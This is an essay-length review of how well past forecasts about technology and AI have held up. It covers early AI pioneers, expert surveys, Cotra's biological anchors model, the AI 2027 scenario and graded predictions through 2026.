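Newcomb's arithmetic was right, but it left out speed. The lift from a wing depends on its area multiplied by the square of its speed. If the weight rises eightfold and the area fourfold, the machine needs twice as much lift from each square foot, and it can get that by flying about 41% faster. Newcomb had explained earlier in the essay that a sloping surface can support any weight if it moves fast enough, but he thought the problem of landing such a machine was insurmountable.

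Newcomb also took an outside view. People had tried to fly for centuries and failed, he wrote, and flight might belong with problems such as squaring the circle, which mathematicians had proved impossible. He could not tell from the failed attempts alone whether this was the right reference class. He did not reject dramatic change in general. He thought flight would have to wait for a great scientific discovery, perhaps a way to control gravity, and allowed that the twentieth century might bring one. The Wrights needed only wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine, all familiar in 1903. A few years later, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted Newcomb's verdict in an account of a long-distance flight.

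Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, made a similar mistake about atomic energy. On 11 September 1933 he told the British Association that experiments had shown hopes of releasing the atom's energy to be "moonshine", according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933). Physicists achieved a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction nine years later. In a broadcast lecture he was more careful, saying that there seemed little prospect of a new source of power "by these processes", meaning the ones he was using in his laboratory. That narrower claim has held up fairly well, because nuclear power came from fission, which nobody discovered until 1938, but it would still have given his listeners the wrong idea about atomic energy.

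These cases prove that distinguished experts can be wrong about what is possible, even shortly before it is achieved. They don't show how often this happens, since both men's remarks are famous for being wrong.

### Does informed opinion expect too little?

Before he reviewed Kahn and Wiener's forecasts, Luke Muehlhauser gave his general impression of technology forecasting in *Futurism's Track Record*. He thought informed opinion almost always massively underestimates what will become technically feasible. Futurists are far more accurate about feasibility, he wrote, but they often expect things too soon and are as bad as everyone else at predicting social effects or which working inventions will sell. He said it would take a systematic survey to be sure.

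The AI results in the tournament fit the first part of his view. The hydrogen and carbon capture results don't really count against it, because those questions were about price and quantity, and both technologies already worked. But four related AI questions and a few famous blunders are not a systematic survey. For technologies that nobody had yet shown to be possible or impossible, Muehlhauser looked at which way opinion in the relevant fields was moving. Few prominent thinkers in 1955 thought human-level AI was possible, more did by 1980, and still more did when he wrote. His approach was a reasonable guide to AI, but it risks treating an idea's popularity as evidence that the idea is right.

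The big collections only partly support his claim about feasibility. Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were right more often about what technology could do than about its effects. But this only compares the writers' predictions of one kind with their predictions of another, and nobody has graded what well-informed people of the time thought about the same inventions.

His claim that futurists predict changes too early has mixed support. Mullins's collection doesn't settle it, because so many of the forecast events still haven't happened. Brooks tried to predict slower progress than the enthusiasts did, but his forecasts were still too early. In the tournament, however, both the experts and the superforecasters expected AI progress to take longer than it did.

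A commenter on Muehlhauser's post gave airships as an example of how hard it is to foresee the uses of a technology. People had the idea in the late seventeenth century and flew a prototype in the mid-nineteenth. In between and afterwards, writers predicted that airships would capture cities and sink navies. They were right that airships would fly but almost entirely wrong about how they would be useful.

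Another commenter thought futurism's worst failures were the things it missed altogether, such as home computers and the web. Someone replied that Murray Leinster had described networked home computers in a 1946 short story, "A Logic Named Joe". A third objected that magazines of the time printed so much varied science fiction that a reader could find a match for almost any later invention. Leinster may have had real insight, but to measure it someone would have to read the other stories from 1946 and count their inventions that never arrived.

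## Scoring AI timelines from the 1950s to the early 2020s

People remember Newcomb and Rutherford for expecting too little, but the founders of artificial intelligence for expecting too much. Anyone who argues that AI forecasts always fail is likely to quote the founders, though only some of the quotations are fair.

### What the founders said

The field takes its name from a workshop plan, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, in which McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten researchers spend two months working on machines that could use language, form concepts, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. The four organisers expected a "significant advance" on at least one of these problems, though the proposal is sometimes retold as a promise to solve AI in one summer. They were more clearly wrong in thinking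 that the main obstacle was people's inability to write good enough programs, rather than the capacity of the machines. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the IBM 701, a large computer of the time, had 73,728 bits of memory, enough for about 1,500 words of text.

Other pioneers gave dates. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion and write music that critics would admire. According to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, Simon and Newell also predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. Chess is the easiest of the four predictions to grade. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, thirty years late, whereas the 30% rule for dates would have allowed three years. In an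 exchange of emails (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Herbert Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again, but a grader could agree only by ignoring the dates.

In his most quoted forecast, Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts to their original sources, thinks the context makes this one less clear, because Simon also expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. But Simon was writing about *comparative* advantage. Even if a machine were better than people at everything, it could still make sense to leave people the jobs where its lead was smallest. The context therefore softens his prediction about employment but not his claim about what machines would be able to do, which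 was wrong.

Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers, wrongly predicted in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Life magazine reported in 1970 that he expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky vehemently denied having said it, and the article is unreliable in other ways. It called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor was fit to explore the Moon by itself for months.

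Some of the founders later changed their dates. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be tackling the hardest problems in science by 1978. By 1970, eight years later, he had postponed this date by 16 years, to about 1994.

### Dreyfus and other sceptics

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this optimism at its height. Brey (2001) recounts that the RAND Corporation hired him to evaluate its AI research, which Newell and Simon led, and released his report over their objections. In that report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) argued that programmers could reproduce only two of four types of intelligent activity. He thought significant progress on the other two would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only existing example.

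Dreyfus predicted the next few decades well. He said that the optimism would fade, that decent chess programs were a long way off, and that computers would struggle with the ambiguity of language. Armstrong and colleagues reviewed his report and found that he was often right for the right reasons. They add that people in 1965 had little reason to believe him, since he was an outsider contradicting the experts.

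Dreyfus's longer-term predictions were much worse. He wrote that nobody could do anything directly towards building intelligent machines, and that the limit of what computers could do might be near. Muehlhauser interprets him as meaning computers programmed with the methods of the 1960s. That reading is generous, because Dreyfus called for a different kind of computer and today's AI runs on digital chips. In 2007 Dreyfus said, "I figure I won and it's over", and a grader that year might well have agreed, so a sceptic's grade can depend heavily on when it is given.

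In a LessWrong discussion, *AI prediction case study 2*, one commenter called Dreyfus a "baseline predictor" who always gives the same answer, so his correct predictions teach us little. The commenter conceded that Dreyfus's reasons make him slightly better than that. This seems fair, because a simple no-change forecast would not have identified ambiguity as a problem.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, may have the best record of the period. He was also one of the Dartmouth organisers, so not all of them were wildly optimistic. In 1961 he said that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a machine whose components work together in large groups, with no single component having a simple job. This reasonably describes today's neural networks, although they run on conventional chips. He thought that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future",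 if they came at all, but he gave no date, so his forecast is harder to fault than Simon's.

### Was the whole field too optimistic?

Most early AI papers did not forecast when machines would match people, so the famous quotations come from a minority of researchers who did. The earliest known survey, from 1972, covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected machines to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years.

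These results put the field somewhere between Simon and Dreyfus. Nearly three quarters of the respondents rejected the sort of date that made the founders notorious, but 59% expected human-level AI by 2022, and by most definitions it had not arrived by then. The typical researcher was too optimistic, though much less so than the people later writers quote. The survey may also understate earlier enthusiasm, since researchers had already had some disappointments by 1972.

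Enthusiasm for AI in the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems such as configuring computer orders. Companies invested heavily in them, but Muehlhauser found little sign that experts of the time thought human-level AI was near. A search for published forecasts found only three from between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power. AI researchers themselves introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the peak of the boom, to warn colleagues that inflated expectations would end badly. The collapse of expert systems is therefore not another failed prediction of human-level AI, since hardly anyone had made that prediction.

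### Always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, tried to assess AI predictions using a database instead of anecdotes. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, two researchers at the Singularity Institute, searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave some date for human-level AI. Armstrong converted each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, the year by which the forecaster gave a 50% chance if one was stated, and the median expert's date if the source covered a group.

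This method sometimes misrepresents what people meant. As AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" can produce dates fifty years apart, although the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. A popular explanation is that forecasters choose such dates because they are close enough to make the work seem important but too far away for anyone to prove the forecasters wrong during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala considered the clustering only weak evidence that experts do this.

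They also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate when the forecaster would die for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those (22%) gave a date for AI within five years of that. AI Impacts later found almost no correlation between people's ages and how far off they thought AI was (−0.017, where 0 means none). People who predict AI soon are often accused of following this pattern, but the data don't support the accusation.

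Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column showing whether a prediction relied on expert authority. As a result, Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and several others were counted as experts in one entry and non-experts in another. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the error and noted that Grace could find it only because the two had shared their data.

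Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by each forecaster's actual field. The first row covers researchers who were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but their predictions clearly differ. AGI researchers were about as optimistic as futurists, and twice as likely as other AI researchers to give a timeline of 10 to 25 years. People who think AGI is near have more reason to work on it, so their optimism may reflect who enters the field rather than what they learn there.

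The collection is also lopsided. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries, which left 65 predictions. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of those came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts also compared public predictions with surveys of similar people. About half the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later, as one would expect if people with exciting views are keener to publish them.

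The cleaned data support the charge against the pioneers. All six predictions from before 1980 put AI closer than the collection's median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only 1.6% of the time. Predictions from before and after 2000 otherwise look much alike, but this is weak evidence that AI is "always twenty years away", because most of the collection dates from a single twenty-year period.

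Even a perfect pattern of that kind would show only that forecasters learned little from the passing years, not that AI is still far off. Armstrong and Sotala sensibly concluded that any predicted date deserves much less confidence.

### Surveys since 2016

Grace has run the best-known modern surveys, asking people who had published at the leading machine learning conferences. In 2016, 352 researchers replied. According to Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, their median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2061. Grace also asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and the median answer was 2138. The two questions are nearly the same, so the 77-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

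The forecast date for human-level AI has since moved closer, to the 2050s in Grace's 2022 survey and to 2047 in a larger one in late 2023. The date for automating every occupation was still as late as 2116. Forecasts of human-level AI went from 45 years away to 24 years away in seven years, so they have not stayed a fixed number of years away.

Forecasts of human-level AI are hard to grade before it arrives, but the 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Alexander graded those forecasts in mid-2023 and was impressed at first. By his count, six milestones had arrived before the experts' median date and six were late, so the experts seemed to have no bias toward early or late dates.

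The dates in his table give a slightly worse result. Six milestones were early, two were on time and eight were late, while the other sixteen were not yet overdue. Three of the late ones had arrived within about a year of the median date. The other five, including folding laundry and beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds, had not arrived. In a second table, however, Alexander treated two of the six early milestones, transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video, as not yet achieved.

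Errors in both directions can be large even when early and late forecasts are evenly balanced. As Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper observed, progress in language and programming was faster than the 2016 respondents expected, while progress in games and robotics was slower. The forecasts with the most distant dates have also been inaccurate. Respondents expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, but it was doing so by 2026.

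The 2022 survey used the same questions, but its forecasts were much less accurate. Alexander counted nine milestones as achieved by mid-2023, and all nine came earlier than the median forecast. Respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of coming so early. Some had happened before the survey. For example, a program had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and met five more milestones, which respondents had put between four and ten years away.

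Alexander suspects that people choose a distance that sounds reasonable, such as "about six years" for something fairly hard, and give the same answer whenever someone asks. In the six years between the two surveys, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later, halfway between what a fixed date and a fixed distance would produce. If he is right, the good results for 2016 were partly luck, because someone who always says "six years" would be right in 2016 and wrong in 2022 about an event that happens in 2022.

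AI can reach a milestone on time without affecting jobs the way people expected. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. He was largely right about reading images, since programs went on to match specialists at many particular tasks, such as finding signs of breast cancer in mammograms. But hospitals kept hiring radiologists, who also choose scans, weigh the results against a patient's history and advise other doctors. If medical schools had taken his advice, hospitals would have had too few radiologists.

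### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate a date instead of collecting opinions. She assumed that AI would match people once developers could afford enough computation to train a system comparable to the human brain. Her forecast had four main inputs:

- the amount of computation that training would take with the methods of 2020, which she estimated from several comparisons with biology (the "anchors"), such as the computing power of a brain
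- how fast better algorithms would reduce that amount
- how fast computation would get cheaper
- how fast developers would increase their spending

The last three inputs determine the growth of *effective compute*, meaning the computation available after allowing for better algorithms. If it grows by the same factor every year, then

$$\text{years to wait} = \frac{\log(\text{computation needed} / \text{computation available})}{\log(\text{yearly growth factor})}$$

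Cotra averaged her anchors, weighted by how plausible she found them, and arrived at a median date of 2052. It is too early to score that date, but the model's inputs can already be checked. Scott Alexander checked them in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using a comparison by John Crox. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a later version of the model, had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

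They had been close on spending and on the price of computation. Their big error was in algorithms, which they expected to become 30% more efficient each year. Efficiency actually rose by about 200% a year, which means it tripled annually.

Alexander puts the required growth at about twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold. At 3.6-fold a year, the formula gives 22 years. Correcting only the figure for algorithms raises the growth rate to about 8.3-fold a year and shortens the time to 13 years. Correcting everything else shortens it by only about one more year. Cotra's full model is more complicated and gave a later date, but when Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version, it gave 2030.

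Cotra based her figure mainly on one study of programs that recognise images. It found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for human-level AI because researchers could not work on it directly, as they could on a simple test. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious gains. The 2012 program's performance was an easy target by then, so even the unadjusted 68% would have been far too low.

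Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on the others. The blogger Nostalgebraist cited that warning as a reason for doubt, although his main objection was that the model relied on computer chips continuing to improve. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs that nobody knew precisely. The criticism about overconfidence has held up well, since the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that Alexander considered typical by 2026. In 2022, Cotra had moved her own median to 2040.

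Many critics had dismissed the forecast because its inputs were so uncertain, and took this as a reason to expect nothing unusual soon. The inputs were uncertain, but the largest error turned out to have pushed the forecast later.

In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passes on a reader, David Schneider-Joseph's, criticism of Cotra's starting point. Cotra judged the AI of 2020 to be roughly 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons have little to do with AI algorithms, so they would have given much the same figure in 2000 or 2040. Yet at the 30% annual improvement Cotra assumed, algorithms would become about 190 times more efficient in twenty years. Anyone who repeated her calculation later with the same comparisons would leave out the progress already made and keep getting a date that was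 too late.

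## Scoring AI forecasts against outcomes up to 2026

Nobody can fully grade Cotra's date of 2052 for another 25 years, but many predictions about AI made one to three years ahead can now be checked. They concern what AI systems can do (capability), how much people use and pay for them (commercial use), and how they affect the economy and public life (wider effects). In 2025 and 2026 most forecasters underestimated both capability and revenue. Forecasts that the wider effects would be small have been right so far.

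### The AI Digest survey

At the turn of 2025 the AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI progress, asked its followers to forecast the coming year, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, later analysed the results. Half the respondents thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Sceptics often accuse people with such views of exaggerating, and these forecasts are a useful test of that charge, at least over one year.

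| Question | At the start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
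| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Of the respondents' five forecasts about capability, two were nearly exact, one was too high and two were too low. Their revenue forecast was far too low, and their forecast of public concern was far too high. A forecast of no change from the figures in the second column would have done worse on every question except the last.

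The FrontierMath result was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards. The RE-Bench outcome is a little uncertain because it covers only five of the test's seven problems and comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch AI thinks rival models might have scored higher.

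Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On the five capability tests, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained it, which is good calibration. On revenue, only 58% did. Other forecasters have been much more overconfident. Carlini (2025) asked readers for 90% ranges on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. On a question about how AI would rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no result can fall within more than half of them.

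OpenAI rates how far its models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The survey's median respondent saw a 30% chance that this rating would rise from "medium" to "high" in 2025, and it did. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people with only basic training. Even this group, which was very worried about AI, underestimated how soon OpenAI would report the danger.

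People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher test scores than other forecasters did, but their forecasts were no more accurate. A good record over one year is therefore weak evidence about whose long-range timeline to trust.

### Todd's comparison

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the persuasion tournament, started a longer project in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, universities and elsewhere. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the panel (LEAP) also includes superforecasters and members of the public, and will run for three years. Not all of its designers are AI enthusiasts; Arvind Narayanan, for example, expects AI to change society slowly.

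The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025, a few months after arguing that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares 18 months of progress with his own expectations and those of superforecasters, the public, AI researchers and company leaders. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

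Three of the capability forecasts show how large the errors were. All were for the end of 2026.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | Median expert: 14%; Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |

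The last measure, from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, is how long the task would take a skilled person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, still put the figure at 30 minutes. It also warned that the test tasks are tidier than real software work, because they come with all the necessary information and require no coordination with colleagues.

Some forecasts for later years have also proved too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert on the panel expected AI to reach 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2030, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. In a survey in April and May 2026, both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have more impact than they had nine months earlier, according to the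 institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

### Two mistakes about trends

Todd traces his own low forecasts to two mistakes. The first was to expect progress to slow back towards its earlier pace. AI had begun improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether this would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the two trends. The faster trend continued. His choice was reasonable at the time, since unusual spurts often fade, and Caplan has won most of his bets by assuming that they will.

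Todd's second mistake was to treat a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% as equal to one from 10% to 12%. Many test scores start low, climb steeply through the middle and flatten out near 100%. On such a curve, he says, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

Odds make this easier to see. If *p* is the share of problems that a system solves, then

$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

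Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds, from 1:49 to 1:24. If a system's odds keep rising by that factor each period, its score will go from 2% to about 42% after five periods and about 93% after nine. Someone who instead adds two percentage points per period will forecast 12% and 20%. The two forecasts are almost the same at first, so the mistake is easy to miss.

Curves of this kind can also lead forecasters to expect too much progress. Some of the AI Digest's respondents argued that SWE-bench scores had reached the steep part of the curve and would soon be near the top. They forecast close to 90%, but progress stopped at about 81%. Epoch AI has no good explanation for the shortfall. Todd says he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

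### How far the comparison can be trusted

Todd published his comparison in October 2026, but several of the forecasts in it run to the end of December. A forecast can be proved too low as soon as AI passes it, but can't be proved too high until its deadline. Grading early therefore makes forecasters look more cautious than they were. For example, Todd could say in October only that his own forecast of $225 billion in yearly revenue for the leading AI companies might prove much too high.

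He also chose which forecasts to compare. Most are about test scores, revenue or mathematics, where AI did unusually well. The AI Digest's questions on SWE-bench and public concern would have added two cases where people expected too much. Like the tournament's AI questions, the forecasts he included aren't independent, because one burst of progress in language models drove nearly all of the outcomes.

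These problems don't overturn his main finding, since people also underestimated several capabilities in the AI Digest survey and the earlier tournament. But the problems do weaken his ranking of the groups. Superforecasters came last on questions where AI progressed quickly, yet they were about as accurate as the experts across all 38 tournament questions.

### Mathematics

The largest error was about mathematics. In the December 2024 edition of her survey, Grace asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd.

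Other groups expected AI to solve a Millennium problem sooner, but they disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a quarter of the LEAP experts put the chance of this happening by 2040 at 81%, while another quarter put it at 30%. Todd gave it a 7% chance by December 2027. He had thought there might be a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. Superforecasters had been similarly doubtful about a much easier test, giving AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-level Olympiad result by 2025.

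AI then did all of the following within seven months of 2026:

- In May it disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. A mathematician writing in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation".
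- On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. As many as 10,000 AI agents had worked on it together, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Linford (2026), in *A Swarm of 10,000 AI Agents Solved Navier-Stokes*, adds that the proof had passed a check in Lean, a program that tests every logical step.
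- In October it proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about the distribution of prime numbers. Human experts worked through that proof, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes.
- On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, in 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

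The researchers' median forecast was about 28 years too late. Even under the 30% rule of Fye and colleagues, it would have counted as correct only if the event had happened between about 2045 and 2063.

Mathematicians still have much work to do before they understand the last of these results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, guided the company's model Claude for months, and that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. But the survey question was only about when AI would solve such a problem, not whether anyone would understand the solution.

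A few people did predict this. Todd mentions Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI, called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". In May 2026 the mathematician who praised the unit distance proof bet that progress was not about to level off, and that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than expected. The bet proved correct within months, though the trend was much easier to see in May 2026 than in July 2025.

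### Revenue and use

Commercial forecasts were also too low. Respondents to the AI Digest's survey forecast annualised revenue, which is a company's current monthly sales projected over a full year, of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI examined why. The survey was partly responsible, because it gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on OpenAI's revenue from the previous August. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic together were already at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling the correct figure would have given them $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew nearly fivefold, so a better starting figure would have removed only a small part of the error.

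Superforecasters underestimated AI revenue again in 2026. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of the year, but by Todd's count the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Use at work also grew slightly more than expected. AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, while most forecasters had expected 4%.

Revenue is a better sign of usefulness than a test score, because customers have to find the product worth buying. But it is a poor measure of AI's effect on the rest of the economy. A firm can spend heavily on AI tools without producing more, as factories did at first with electric power.

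### The scenario *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the best-known dramatic forecast of these years. It tells a month-by-month story in which AI takes over the work of programmers and then of AI researchers, and becomes superintelligent (far more capable than any person) during 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote a similar piece in 2021 about the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the 2021 piece as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of what followed.

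The AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, grades the scenario by *pace*. A pace of 75% means progress the scenario expected in nine months took a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found in February that progress on the measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the group estimated 70–90%.

Some of that improvement may come from changes in the grading. The August figure leaves out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including one of the scenario's clearer misses, which had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified when the best actual score was 74.5%. The score also depends on the averaging method. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58–66% when they averaged by category, but a mean of 75% and a median of 84% when they counted each prediction separately. They preferred the lower result.

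The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It was $38 billion a year for the largest AI company by September 2026, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd. The forecast that Chinese models would be six months behind American ones was about right, since one analysis puts the gap at seven months.

The predictions about governments and the public did worse. In the scenario, the Chinese state brings the country's AI projects together in mid-2026 and prioritizes acquiring computer chips for them. The AI Futures Project has seen no sign of this. It considers its forecast of public concern its biggest error, although it suspects that the survey question it chose misses how much more people now talk about AI.

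All these grades cover the least dramatic part of the scenario. The automation of AI research, superintelligence and the struggle for control come later, so nobody can grade them yet. Its authors presented the scenario as a single likely path and did not intend 2027 as their median date. Lifland's median for AI that outperforms the best programmers was 2030. In early 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group's forecasts now assume that no government or company deliberately slows AI development.

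### What company leaders predicted

Todd's rule is that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to 18 months. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that lists prominent predictions, reports a much worse record. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, it marked one correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were Hinton's remark about radiologists, Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and claims by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

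In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. It was not doing so by September 2025, so the forecast failed. Under Todd's rule, he would have had until September 2026, but a grader would still have to decide whether he meant all code or only code written at AI companies.

Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a miss, but Lifland and Kokotajlo judged their own similar prediction, that AI would "function more like employees" in 2025, to be fairly accurate. They were thinking of coding agents, which were spreading quickly, while few people used agents to book travel or order food. Both verdicts are defensible because "join the workforce" has no numerical threshold.

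One correct prediction out of five is too small a sample to outweigh Todd's more favorable verdict. The website also selects the most dramatic claims, which are probably less accurate than a chief executive's average claim. Still, all three leaders' misses were in the same direction. Company leaders have an interest in making AI sound imminent, so their dates should be adjusted somewhat later. Under Todd's rule, something promised within six months would be delayed by at most a year.

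### The State of AI Report

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has ended each edition since 2018 with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. Of the 69 graded so far, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The report fixes its predictions in advance, which avoids choosing cases afterwards, and publishes a reason for every grade, but it does its own grading.

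Answering "no" to every prediction would have been right for 36 of the 69, or 52%, if partial hits count as misses. The report did slightly worse than that. But an event as specific as a particular takeover is unlikely in any given year, so getting nearly half of such predictions right takes knowledge of the field.

The authors were better at predicting technology than politics and finance. In an analysis of their predictions up to 2024 that gave half credit for partial hits, they scored 75% on industry and 63% on research, but 38% on both geopolitics and investment. Many of the predictions that missed came true after their deadline. In 2018, for example, the authors expected access to Asian chip makers to become an open part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, but this took until 2022. Their worst recent miss, by their own account, was a sceptical prediction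 that investment in humanoid robots would dwindle because the robots had not found a market.

### Output, jobs and public opinion

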